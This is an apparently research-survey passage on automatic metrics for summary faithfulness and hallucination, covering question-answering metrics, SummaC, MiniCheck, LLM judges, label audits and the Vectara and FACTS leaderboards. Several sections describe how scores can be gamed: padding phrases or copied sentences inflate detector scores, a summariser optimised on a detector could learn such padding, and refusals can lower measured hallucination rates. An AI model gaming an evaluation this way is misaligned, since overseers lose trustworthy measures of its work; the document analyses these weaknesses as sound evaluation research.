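The metrics can also miss errors because they filter out some questions. QAFactEval discarded the questions for about 30% of the selected phrases, compared with less than 5% for QuestEval, which generates several questions per phrase. An error in a phrase that loses its questions affects the score only if it also appears in a question about another phrase.

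### Metrics built on language models

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes question-answering metrics as dependent on their question generator and answering model, and as better suited to extractive than abstractive content. General language models can now both write and answer the questions, and can recognise many paraphrases. But a larger model does not necessarily write better questions. When Manakul and colleagues used GPT-3 to write MQAG's questions instead of a smaller model trained for the task, the correlation fell from 0.508 to 0.392 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.396 to 0.130 on XSum. GPT-3 also produced the requested 50 questions for only about 26% of the summaries.

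*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write and answer the questions. At first, the model tended to write only questions whose answer was "yes". Such questions avoid the paraphrase problem but make chance matches much more likely, since every summary would pass if the model always answered "yes". The researchers changed the prompt so that the model wrote an answer key along with the questions and could take its earlier answers into account. They also checked whether the model gave the same answers twice for the same text, as a reliable evaluator should.

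*Cross-Examination Framework* (2026) combines question generation and answering in one process, so that mistakes in one step are less likely to carry over into the next. This addresses the compounding errors that Maynez and colleagues suspected. A question can still contain an unsupported premise from the summary, even if the model makes no mistake.

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the older procedure more closely. A language model writes 4 to 10 questions about the summary, answers them, and then answers them again from the source. It is prompted to write "how" and "why" questions as well as questions about names and dates, which should catch some errors in verbs and explanations. It must return "UNANSWERABLE" if the source lacks the information, and must not add anything the source doesn't explicitly state.

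The answers are then compared by word overlap or by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. One word-overlap measure is ROUGE-1 F1, which is essentially the same as token F1, so "paramedics" and "emergency responders" would again score 0. Embeddings should handle this pair better, but they can rate two different names or dates as similar. Answers to "why" questions can be even harder to compare, because there are many correct ways to give a reason. A limit of 10 questions also leaves much of a long summary unchecked.

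Nguyen and colleagues report rank correlations of up to 0.683 with human judgements of consistency on long documents. This is the best result across several datasets, and it is for scores of whole summaries. The tests of QAFactEval showed that a metric can score whole summaries well and still point to the wrong phrases.

LongSumEval needs to locate errors correctly because it sends each mismatch back to a language model, which revises the summary. For the matchbox collector, the feedback could be that the source has no answer to "What have I been collecting for 15 years?", which the summary answers with "matchbox labels". The error is the invented 15 years, but a model that relies on this feedback could remove the labels and keep the number. A model that also reads the article might identify the 15 years as the error.

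Writers of plain-language medical summaries deliberately add explanations that the source lacks. *PlainQAFact* (2025) found that existing metrics were poor at judging whether these additions were correct, and introduced a question-answering metric that also retrieves outside information. This metric can distinguish helpful explanations from false ones, but because it measures whether the additions are factual, a summary can pass without being faithful to its source.

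## Tests of entailment models and language-model judges

Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment models, which check a summary against its source without using questions. An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The source serves as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, so the check needs no reference, like the question-answering metrics.

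This check measures only whether the source supports the output. A system that copies the first sentence of every article should get a perfect score, because every sentence entails itself. Such a system gets a low ROUGE score on XSum, but an entailment model does not measure whether the copied sentence was worth reporting, so researchers have to measure that separately.

### SummaC's sentence-by-sentence method

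Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models went badly. Laban and colleagues cite one study in which choosing summaries with an entailment model increased the number of errors, and another in which such models reached only 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They blame the length of the texts, because entailment datasets consist mostly of pairs of single sentences and models trained on them perform poorly when the premise has 50 sentences or more.

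SummaC compares every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary. The table shows the entailment probabilities for an example with four source sentences and three summary sentences. The source does not support the last summary sentence.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
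| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Best support | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the best support for each summary sentence and averages the results:

score = (1 / N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and N is the number of summary sentences. The example scores (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3, or 0.67, and the 0.04 marks the summary sentence with the error. When the researchers gave the same kind of model the whole source and the whole summary, it estimated a 0.91 probability of entailment.

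Averaging sentence scores weakens the rule that one error makes a summary unfaithful. In a ten-sentence summary with nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04, the average is 0.89, so the same error lowers the score much less than it does in the three-sentence example. Taking the minimum would follow the strict rule and give both summaries 0.04. But on the SummaC benchmark, the minimum had a balanced accuracy of 68.8%, lower than both the average (72.1%) and the score of the best-supported sentence (69.1%). As in the study of averaging bias, the minimum's lower accuracy could be due to false alarms by the model, lenient human labels or both.

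A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the probabilities for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal bands and combines the counts using weights learned from 10,000 artificial examples. It then averages the results over the summary's sentences, as before. SummaC-Conv reached 74.4%, compared with 69.4% for QuestEval, and processed about 19 times as many documents per minute.

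SummaC's lead was smaller on Maynez's XSum annotations. SummaC-Conv scored 66.4% and the simpler version 58.4%, while a program that only checks for names missing from the article scored 63.3%.

In Laban and colleagues' results, comparing sentence pairs helps only some models, although they call it crucial. For a model trained on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, splitting both texts into sentences raised accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. Their final system uses a model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset. In the simpler version of SummaC, that model scored 72.1% whether it compared sentences or whole texts, and 73.1% when the researchers split only the summary. Keeping the source whole probably helped because a summary sentence often combines facts from several source sentences, none of which entails it alone.

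### Thresholds and newer summaries

Deciding whether a score such as 0.67 counts as faithful requires a threshold. In their AggreFact comparison, Tang and colleagues chose thresholds using one part of the data and tested the detectors on another. For every detector they analysed, the average threshold was higher on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. XSum summaries use more new wording, so even faithful ones get lower scores, while on CNN/DailyMail a small departure from the article may indicate an error. A threshold that suits one dataset will therefore tend to accept or reject too many summaries on the other.

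The researchers also grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The newest group contains summaries by the pretrained models BART, PEGASUS and T5. The table gives balanced accuracy for five of the nine detectors.

| Detector | CNN/DailyMail, oldest systems (%) | CNN/DailyMail, newest systems (%) | XSum, newest systems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.0 |
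| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 61.6 | 65.9 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 | 61.6 |
| Goyal and Durrett's detector | 69.7 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes-or-no verdict | 74.3 | 66.2 | 62.6 |

Tang and colleagues report that detectors score about 10 points lower on average on newer CNN/DailyMail summaries, but the average drop across all nine detectors is closer to 13 points, from 72.6% to 59.8%. Scores on XSum show no such drop. Most of the annotated CNN/DailyMail summaries come from older systems, which made obvious errors such as repeated text. A detector can therefore improve its overall score without getting better at finding the errors that newer systems make.

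No detector was best in every comparison. Goyal and Durrett's detector led on the newest XSum summaries, but training on Maynez's annotations of other XSum summaries had given it an advantage. On the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, SummaC-Conv led when each annotated dataset had its own threshold. With a single threshold per detector, SummaC-Conv fell to 61.0% and QuestEval rose to 70.2%, although QuestEval's lead over the other trained detectors was not statistically significant.

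Detection rates also depend on the type of error. Among summaries whose only error was an extrinsic noun phrase, the simpler version of SummaC detected 81.8% on CNN/DailyMail and 48.6% on XSum. ChatGPT with the yes-or-no prompt detected 63.2% and 74.2%, respectively.

### The bias towards copied text

Entailment models can learn to treat shared words as a sign of support. Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *FALSESUM* using 1,431 human-labelled sentences from CNN/DailyMail summaries, which they divided into five groups by how closely the wording followed the article.

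One of the tested models was trained on FactCC, a set of artificial errors made with fixed rules, such as swapping one name for another. In the group with a median overlap of 0.9 out of 1, this model scored close to 50%, no better than guessing. Most of its mistakes were accepting unfaithful sentences. An entailment model with this bias would favour summarisers that copy, even when they combine copied phrases into a false statement.

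To fix this, they trained the model on false sentences that look like real summaries. They first trained a generator to fill in blanks in CNN/DailyMail reference sentences from a shuffled list of phrases. They then removed the correct phrases from the list, so the generator had to use other phrases from the article or make something up. From a sentence about two Pennsylvania judges who pleaded guilty to federal fraud charges, it produced "Many of the children face federal fraud charges".

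An entailment model with 100,000 of these examples added to its training data averaged 74.2% on four tests, compared with 69.0% for one trained with FactCC's examples. The first model did better in all five overlap groups, and the gap was largest in the 0.9 group.

Some of the artificial labels are wrong. Utama and colleagues checked 200 of the sentences meant to be unfaithful and found that only 86% of those intended to have intrinsic errors and 81% of those intended to have extrinsic errors were unfaithful. The examples labelled faithful are CNN/DailyMail references, many of which Rashkin's annotators rejected. The gains suggest that a model can learn from noisy labels, but it may also learn to accept the kinds of additions journalists make.

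### Checking each claim with MiniCheck

A source may support only part of a summary sentence. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) cites an interview in which one speaker relays the airlines' argument that weather and labour problems are beyond their control. The other speaker accepts the excuse for weather but not for labour. A summary sentence states that airlines blame both and that "experts disagree". It makes four claims, because it reports two excuses and says that experts reject each one. Only the claim that experts reject the weather excuse is unsupported, and a checker has to combine several remarks to detect this.

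Tang, Laban and Durrett created training data that requires this kind of reasoning. For some of the examples, they started from a sentence written by a person and followed these steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the sentence into separate facts.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which support it only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences. The document supports the original sentence.
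4. GPT-4 writes another version that leaves out one of the sentences. If a further check finds that the fact no longer follows, this document serves as an example of missing support.

The two documents can be nearly identical, so a model can't tell them apart by counting shared words. The researchers made other examples by removing sentences from real documents in a similar way. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on 14,000 artificial examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

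They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten human-labelled datasets of summaries, answers and other claims. The benchmark's CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries come from AggreFact's newest group. Every checker used the midpoint of its scale as its threshold. AlignScore, in the table below, is an earlier model trained on 4.7 million examples.

| Checker | CNN/DailyMail (%) | XSum (%) | Average of ten datasets (%) | Cost of the whole test |
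|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 75.3 | $107 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.2 | 72.4 | 74.1 | $165 |
| MiniCheck | 69.9 | 74.3 | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| AlignScore | 52.4 | 71.4 | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| QAFactEval | 54.3 | 62.1 | 66.5 | $1.87 |
| SummaC-Conv | 65.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 | $0.85 |

MiniCheck's average score was within a point of GPT-4's, at less than 1/400 of the cost, but the larger MiniCheck 7B did badly on VeriGray's harder summaries. The fixed threshold probably lowered some older detectors' scores. SummaC-Conv scored 54.5% on XSum here, but 67.0% in AggreFact's comparison, where the researchers chose thresholds to suit the data.

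Splitting each sentence into claims and checking them separately barely helped, though it seems the natural way to apply the strict rule. GPT-4's average rose by 0.3 points while its cost doubled, and MiniCheck's average fell by 1.4 points. Checking claims separately can still show which part of a sentence is wrong, but it also gives the checker more chances to reject a faithful sentence by mistake, which may explain MiniCheck's lower score.

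### Raising a score without improving the summary

A detector can agree with human labels for the wrong reasons. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six detectors for this problem: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (another trained model) and GPT-4o-mini prompted to give a consistency score.

The study first trained a small classifier to predict the human labels from surface features such as word overlap. Items counted as easy if the classifier was confident and right, and as hard if it was confident and wrong. All six detectors did best on the easy items and much worse on the hard ones. This suggests that they rely on similar surface cues, but wrong human labels could produce the same pattern. If an annotator mislabels an obviously faithful summary, the classifier will confidently disagree with the label, and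 the summary will count as hard.

Editing the summaries gives clearer evidence. Ramprasad and Wallace compared how metric scores changed when people minimally corrected unfaithful summaries with how they changed after harmless edits, such as paraphrasing. SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and UniEval were overly sensitive to the harmless edits, and QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after the corrections. GPT-4o-mini's scores most reliably rose after corrections and stayed stable after harmless edits.

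Adding a random source sentence to an unfaithful summary often raised its score as much as correcting the error did. Averaging helps explain this. In the SummaC example, adding a copied sentence with a support of 1.00 raises the average from 0.67 to 0.75, although the unsupported sentence is still there.

Phrases with no content also inflated scores. The fragment "the document discusses", submitted as a whole summary, scored more than 0.2 points higher than real summaries on SummaC-Conv and the three trained models. Added to the end of a summary, such phrases raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15. The researchers also give two handpicked examples. One addition raised AlignScore's score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4 from 0.33 to 0.76, which would reverse the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Another raised MiniCheck's score for a sentence about water from 0.005 to 0.49, just below that threshold.

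Few ordinary summaries contain such phrases, so these results matter most when someone optimises for the score. A summariser trained to score well on one of these detectors could learn to add such phrases instead of correcting its errors.

GPT-4o-mini was robust to the padding, but it sometimes scored a true claim above the one the source supported. Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether it relied on the source or on its own knowledge, using a dataset that pairs true claims from Wikipedia with false versions, and ordinary articles with rewritten ones that support the false claims. With a rewritten article, the false claim is the faithful one, but GPT-4o-mini scored the true claim higher in 3.1% of cases. With an ordinary article, it scored the unsupported false claim higher in only 0.2%.

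The 3.1% is small, but the test may understate the problem for summaries. The rewritten articles support a competing claim, while the Goldsmith article contains nothing that contradicts "2016". It therefore gives a judge that has learned the election date little reason to reject that year, as with the green jackets in VeriGray.

### Finding the unsupported words

Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, compared methods that mark the hallucinated words in a summary. This shows an editor what to change, which a verdict on the whole summary doesn't. Their own method hides each word of the output and tries to recover it from the source. If the model cannot confidently match a word to anything in the source, the method marks it as hallucinated. For any other word, the best match shows the reader where in the source to check it.

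Researchers used RAGTruth, a dataset of news summaries and answers by six language models in which people marked the hallucinated passages. These passages make up only 2.9% of the characters in the test summaries.

| Method | Marked characters that were hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated characters found (%) | F1, summaries (%) | F1, answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to list hallucinated passages | 64.1 | 37.9 | 47.6 | 39.8 |
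| LettuceDetect, trained to label each word | 60.2 | 35.5 | 44.6 | 64.4 |
| Yamada and Arase's method | 42.8 | 38.0 | 40.3 | 54.8 |

The first two columns are for summaries, where every method found less than two-fifths of the hallucinated text. Hallucinations may be harder to detect in summaries than in answers partly because summaries contain fewer of them to learn from.

Yamada and Arase then checked 700 words from summaries and answers by hand. Their method misjudged 12 of the 71 words that added something unsupported (roughly, extrinsic hallucinations), but 32 of the 41 that contradicted the source (roughly, intrinsic hallucinations). The method has the same weakness as the word lookup that would accept "UKIP", because a word that misstates the source often closely matches a word in the source.

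### Using models to correct the labels

All of these results depend on human labels, some of which are wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets, including both parts of AggreFact. Four language models judged every item, and at least one disagreed with the human label on 40% of them. Another model then assessed the four models' reasoning, which left 344 items with a plausible argument against the label. Two of the researchers reviewed each of these items alongside the argument.

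Seo and colleagues classed 117 items as mislabelled (6.7% of the collection), 159 as ambiguous (9.1%) and 68 as mistakes by the models. They warn against applying these figures to the original datasets, because they had already filtered out many unclear claims, balanced the labels and left most items unreviewed.

Some ambiguous items require outside knowledge, such as the fact that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. The model o3-mini accepted 81% of these items when the prompt had no examples and 44% when it had nine worked examples. A prompt can therefore change how strictly a judge treats outside knowledge, even if the prompt never mentions the subject.

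Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the nine checkers. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, for three of them.

| Checker | Original labels | Rank | Revised labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |

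Testing models against the revised labels is circular, because a label could change only if a language model had produced an argument against it. The revisions were therefore bound to favour models that reason in a similar way. Seo and colleagues left the four models used to question the labels out of the comparison. But o1 comes from the same company as two of them, while MiniCheck, which is trained quite differently, compared less well with the other models after the revisions.

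The reviewers also saw the model's argument before they decided, and it may have swayed them, as GPT-4's suggestions seem to have swayed the StorySumm freelancers.

On the ambiguous items, o1 got a macro F1 of 9.4 against the original labels, far below what guessing would give. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is because the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. A simpler explanation is that these items entered the set because language models disagreed with their labels, so another language model will probably disagree too.

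Most of the revisions also changed labels from unsupported to supported. Among the CNN/DailyMail items, the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. Zhang, Feng and Zhou searched only among summaries labelled "faithful", so the errors they found were unfaithful summaries that had been given that label.

### Blind review

The best reply to the circularity objection is to have people judge the items without seeing the models' outputs. Nahum and colleagues did this for the labels that conflicted with their four models' outputs, including those for 63 of the 160 XSum items. Two experts saw the items in random order and judged them separately before discussing any disagreements.

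The experts sided with the models on fewer than half of the disputed XSum items. The models had flagged some real errors, but replacing every disputed label with the models' label would have added more errors than it removed. The models' confidence helped identify which labels were wrong. Across the study's four datasets, the experts agreed with the models over two-thirds of the time when the models were more than 95% confident in a different label.

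Hiding the labels doesn't completely remove the bias. Only about one in ten of the XSum labels was "faithful", so at least 46 of the 63 disputed items must originally have been labelled "unfaithful". An expert who knew that every item was disputed could often have guessed which label the models gave.

Reviewing only the disputed items can also raise the models' scores but never lower them. On the XSum sample, the models' agreement with the labels rose from 60.6% to 77.5%. A fair estimate would also require a blind check of items on which the models and the labels agreed.

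Zhang, Feng and Zhou avoided this problem by drawing summaries at random. An annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' verdicts or the benchmark labels. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. A lenient judge can have a low disagreement rate even if it misses many errors. If 10% of the sentences are unfaithful, a judge that accepts every sentence will disagree with the annotator on only 10%.

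Newer comparisons differ on how close judges come to human agreement. In *FACTUM* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B judged whether sources supported statements in long answers with citations. Its average kappa with the human labels was 0.68, compared with 0.71 between two people. With only 100 decisions, that gap could easily be due to chance. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), which used 900 answers to general questions, every automatic method agreed with a person substantially less than two people agreed with each other.

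The tasks probably explain much of this difference. The judge in *FACTUM* made narrow decisions about whether a source supports a statement. In the other study, people judged whether answers were correct, while some of the automatic methods checked them strictly against a reference answer. Those methods mostly erred by flagging correct answers as hallucinations.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compares judges on texts that language models wrote from supplied data. The researchers labelled 540 texts for faithfulness without seeing an initial judge's scores, adjusted the judge's prompt to match their labels, and kept another 108 texts for testing. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with their labels on both sets, but running it on all the texts would have cost too much, so they used Kimi as their main judge.

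## Hallucination rates measured on current models and news assistants

AI companies release models too often for people to read thousands of summaries by each one, so organisations that publish hallucination rates for current models use automatic judges. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs one such leaderboard, and researchers at Google built another, FACTS Grounding. The two can give very different results for the same model. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed on 13.6% of the articles in Vectara's leaderboard and 31.0% of the prompts in FACTS Grounding.

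### Vectara's summaries

Vectara gives each model an article and asks for a summary. It then runs its own detector, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), which compares the summary with the article and produces a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination:

hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / articles that the model summarised

The prompt asks for a "concise and factual summary" of at most 20% of the article's length. The model must use only the information in the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. This is stricter than most definitions of faithfulness, which allow inferences such as working out George Harrison's age from two dates. But the prompt doesn't control the scoring, so a sound inference raises the hallucination rate only if HHEM scores it as a hallucination.

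If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model is supposed to reply with a fixed sentence saying that it cannot summarise the text. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate. It also reports an answer rate, because a model could otherwise look better by skipping difficult articles. Its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

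Refusals can still lower the measured hallucination rate within that limit. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles but refuses 5 of those 10. Its answer rate is 95%, so it qualifies for the chart, and its hallucination rate falls from 10% to 5 out of 95, or 5.3%.

The first version of the leaderboard used 1,000 articles. By 2025 the top models' scores were close together, so Vectara replaced the test set with one of 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The new articles cover fields such as law, medicine, finance and sport, and about half are deliberately complex. The easier texts include a news article about panic attacks, and the harder ones include a manual explaining which pins on a chip determine how a device starts up. The articles are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

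Hallucination rates were much higher on the new set, and higher for long and complex articles than for short and simple ones. A higher rate on the new version therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model got worse.

When the new version launched, shortly after Gemini 3 Pro came out in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro did not make the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists a May 2026 update to the project, with more than 100 models and the HHEM-2.3 version of the detector. Companies have since replaced many of the models in the launch results, so those rates are more useful for understanding the test than for judging the models people now use.

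A small, cheap model beat much more capable ones, possibly because it copies more. The published results do not show how much each model copied, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

With more than 7,700 articles, the margin of error on a rate of 10% is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 1,000 articles. This margin accounts for chance in which articles were selected, but not for HHEM's mistakes, which adding articles does not correct. Vectara's announcement does not report how often HHEM's judgments match people's. HHEM flagged 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, so it can have wrongly flagged at most 3.3% of them, but the results don't show how many hallucinations it missed.

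Vectara also has a commercial interest in the result. Its announcement ends by offering companies HHEM and a hallucination corrector. Vectara benefits if hallucinations look common and HHEM looks like the standard way to find them, though it has no obvious interest in which models rank highest.

### FACTS Grounding and its judges

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with more varied tasks. People wrote 1,719 prompts, each combining a document, a request and an instruction to rely only on the document. The requests are for summaries, answers to questions or rewrites of the text. The documents average 2,500 tokens, with some as long as 32,000, and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning.

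A judge accepts a response only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The original panel had three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the score was the average share of responses they accepted. Two of the judges had instructions to be very strict and to use world knowledge only when it was "truly trivial". They still had to decide whether a fact such as the year of a London election was trivial.

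The researchers used several judges because models tend to rate their own outputs higher, by an average of 3.23% in this study. The judges differed much more in strictness. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 69.2% of the responses that OpenAI's o1-preview gave to the public prompts, while GPT-4o accepted 50.1% of the same responses.

A model could do well on such a test with responses that contain little information. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, the document might support the response "the company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", but that does not answer the question. The same judges therefore also decide whether each response meets the request. If all three agree that it does not, the response is ineligible and counts as a failure.

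This check catches only the worst cases, as Jacovi and colleagues intended. In a test on 450 responses, each of the three judges seems to have missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible ones. Since all three must agree, the panel cannot catch more than the most lenient judge, which caught about 19%. Disqualification lowered the models' average scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 points, but this swapped the top two models.

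### New judges for the same prompts

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the prompts but replaces the panel with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changes the judges' instructions. The researchers compared the old and new judges with human labels on 320 responses. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that people accepted 252 of these responses (78.8%) and rejected 68. The counts in the table follow from the same figures.

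| Judge | Version of prompt | Grounded responses rejected, out of 252 | Ungrounded responses accepted, out of 68 | All responses accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Original | 3 | 58 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 29 | 48 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 54 | 49 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Revised | 42 | 35 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 | Revised | 69 | 22 | 64.1 |

The old judges accepted an average of 85.9% of these responses and the new ones 70.3%. The responses were identical, so the drop of almost 16 points came entirely from the change of judges and instructions. The wording of the instructions makes a large difference, since GPT-5 accepted 88.4% of the responses with the original prompt, 24 points more than with the revised one.

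This is about the same as the drop in published scores. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, which collects scores for the benchmark, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%. Under the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2%. The preview may differ from the released model, but the lower scores need not mean that either model became less faithful.

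The new panel is better at finding unsupported claims. Its members missed 42% of the ungrounded responses on average, compared with 76% for the old panel. But they also rejected 22% of the grounded ones, up from 11%. More than half of each new judge's rejections (69 of 115 for GPT-5) were mistakes according to the human labels, although some of those labels may be wrong too.

These errors also compress the scores. If a fraction g of a model's responses is grounded, and every model's responses are equally hard to judge, the panel's expected score before the eligibility check is:

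score = g × 0.78 + (1 − g) × 0.42

A model that never made an unsupported claim would score only 78%, and a real difference of 10 points between two models would appear as less than 4. The assumption cannot be exactly right, because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored 36.2% and 29.3%, below the 42% that the formula gives a model with no grounded responses. The judges must be stricter with some models' responses than with others', or the eligibility check must have removed many of them. Still, the formula shows why a score of 70% does not mean that 30% of the responses contained a hallucination.

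Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score, 74.2%, among the 15 models in the December 2025 launch results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed at 69% to 70%, too close to rank reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter.

Two of the top three models at launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, were also the judges, and the panel no longer includes an Anthropic model. If the judges favour their own writing as the earlier ones did, Google and OpenAI benefit. Such a bias can't explain much of the ranking, though, because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came last.

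Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) states that Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, runs the tests and holds the private prompts. But Google owns Kaggle, and Google employees designed the benchmark. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, written for newsrooms, also warns readers to consider who does the measuring.

### The same models on both leaderboards

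The table compares the two launch results. The FACTS column is 100 minus the score, so it includes responses that failed to meet the request. FACTS tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons before answering.

| Model | Vectara: summaries flagged (%) | FACTS Grounding, second version: responses failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | More than 10 | 30.4 |
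| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10 | 38.2 |
| Grok 4 | More than 10 | 45.3 |

Differences between the documents probably explain little of the gap. Both sets contain texts of up to 32,000 tokens from similar fields. Half of the other set is deliberately complex, whereas the FACTS prompt writers avoided specialist requests, which should, if anything, make the FACTS rates lower.

Both leaderboards give one verdict per response, but responses may be longer on FACTS, which calls for long answers, than on the other test, which limits summaries to a fifth of the article's length. A longer response usually contains more claims that could be wrong, so a model could fail more often on FACTS without making more errors per claim.

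The two tests also apply the one-error rule differently. The FACTS judges are told to fail a response for a single unsupported claim. HHEM gives the whole summary one score, and a small error in a long, otherwise accurate summary may not push that score below 0.5.

Both tests require the model to use only the source, so true additions such as "2016" count as faults in principle. If an answer is unhelpful, FACTS marks it ineligible and counts it as a failure, while the other leaderboard leaves refusals out. Counting ineligible answers as failures made a difference of less than three points in the first version of FACTS. Cheng and colleagues do not report the difference with the new judges.

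Differences between the judges are the most likely cause of much of the gap. On the 320 responses with human labels, the new panel's failure rate was 29.7%, more than 8 points above the human rate of 21.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's two results are about 17 points apart, so if the panel is equally strict with that model, its strictness would account for about half of the difference. HHEM may also be too lenient, but no comparable human check accompanies its results.

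GPT-5's 30.4% is close to the 27% that its VeriGray results imply for a five-sentence summary, but this is probably a coincidence, because VeriGray's articles were unusually difficult.

### Tests of knowledge and search

The FACTS Score, Google's best-known figure from this project, is an average of four tests, not a grounding score. Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%. The tests include questions chosen for their difficulty, so Hacks/Hackers overstates the result when it concludes that even the best models get facts wrong roughly one time in three. One of the tests, FACTS Parametric, asks short factual questions without providing a document. Its makers kept only questions that five other models had all answered incorrectly, and they count "I don't know" as a failure. On this test, GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the time and scored 16.0%.

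Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory (76.4%, up from 63.2%) but lower on grounding (69.0%, down from 74.2%). A model can therefore improve at recalling facts without improving at keeping to a document. Better recall may even make a model more likely to add true details that the document lacks, though the scores do not show which claims the judges rejected.

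FACTS Search is closer to how people use AI assistants, because the model has to find its own sources. Every model answers the same 1,884 questions using the Brave search engine, and Gemini 2.0 Flash compares each answer with a reference. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% correctly, GPT-5 77.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 73.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 16.9% of the questions, but it was right on 88.2% of those it attempted, slightly more often than Gemini 3 Pro.

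These rates count correct answers, whether or not they are grounded. The judge does not check whether the pages a model found support its answer, or whether it cites them. A model that could answer correctly without searching would get full credit even after a useless search. The test also provides little evidence about news, because the researchers kept only questions whose answers were unlikely to change in the next five years.

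### News assistants graded by journalists

In *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants* (February 2025), the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects then rated each answer on accuracy, attribution of sources, impartiality, context and other criteria. An answer counted as having a significant issue if it had one on any criterion.

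By this standard, 51% of the answers had a significant issue. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced a factual error, such as a wrong number or date. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article. The 13% figure is the closest to a conventional hallucination rate, because anyone can check a quotation against the cited article.

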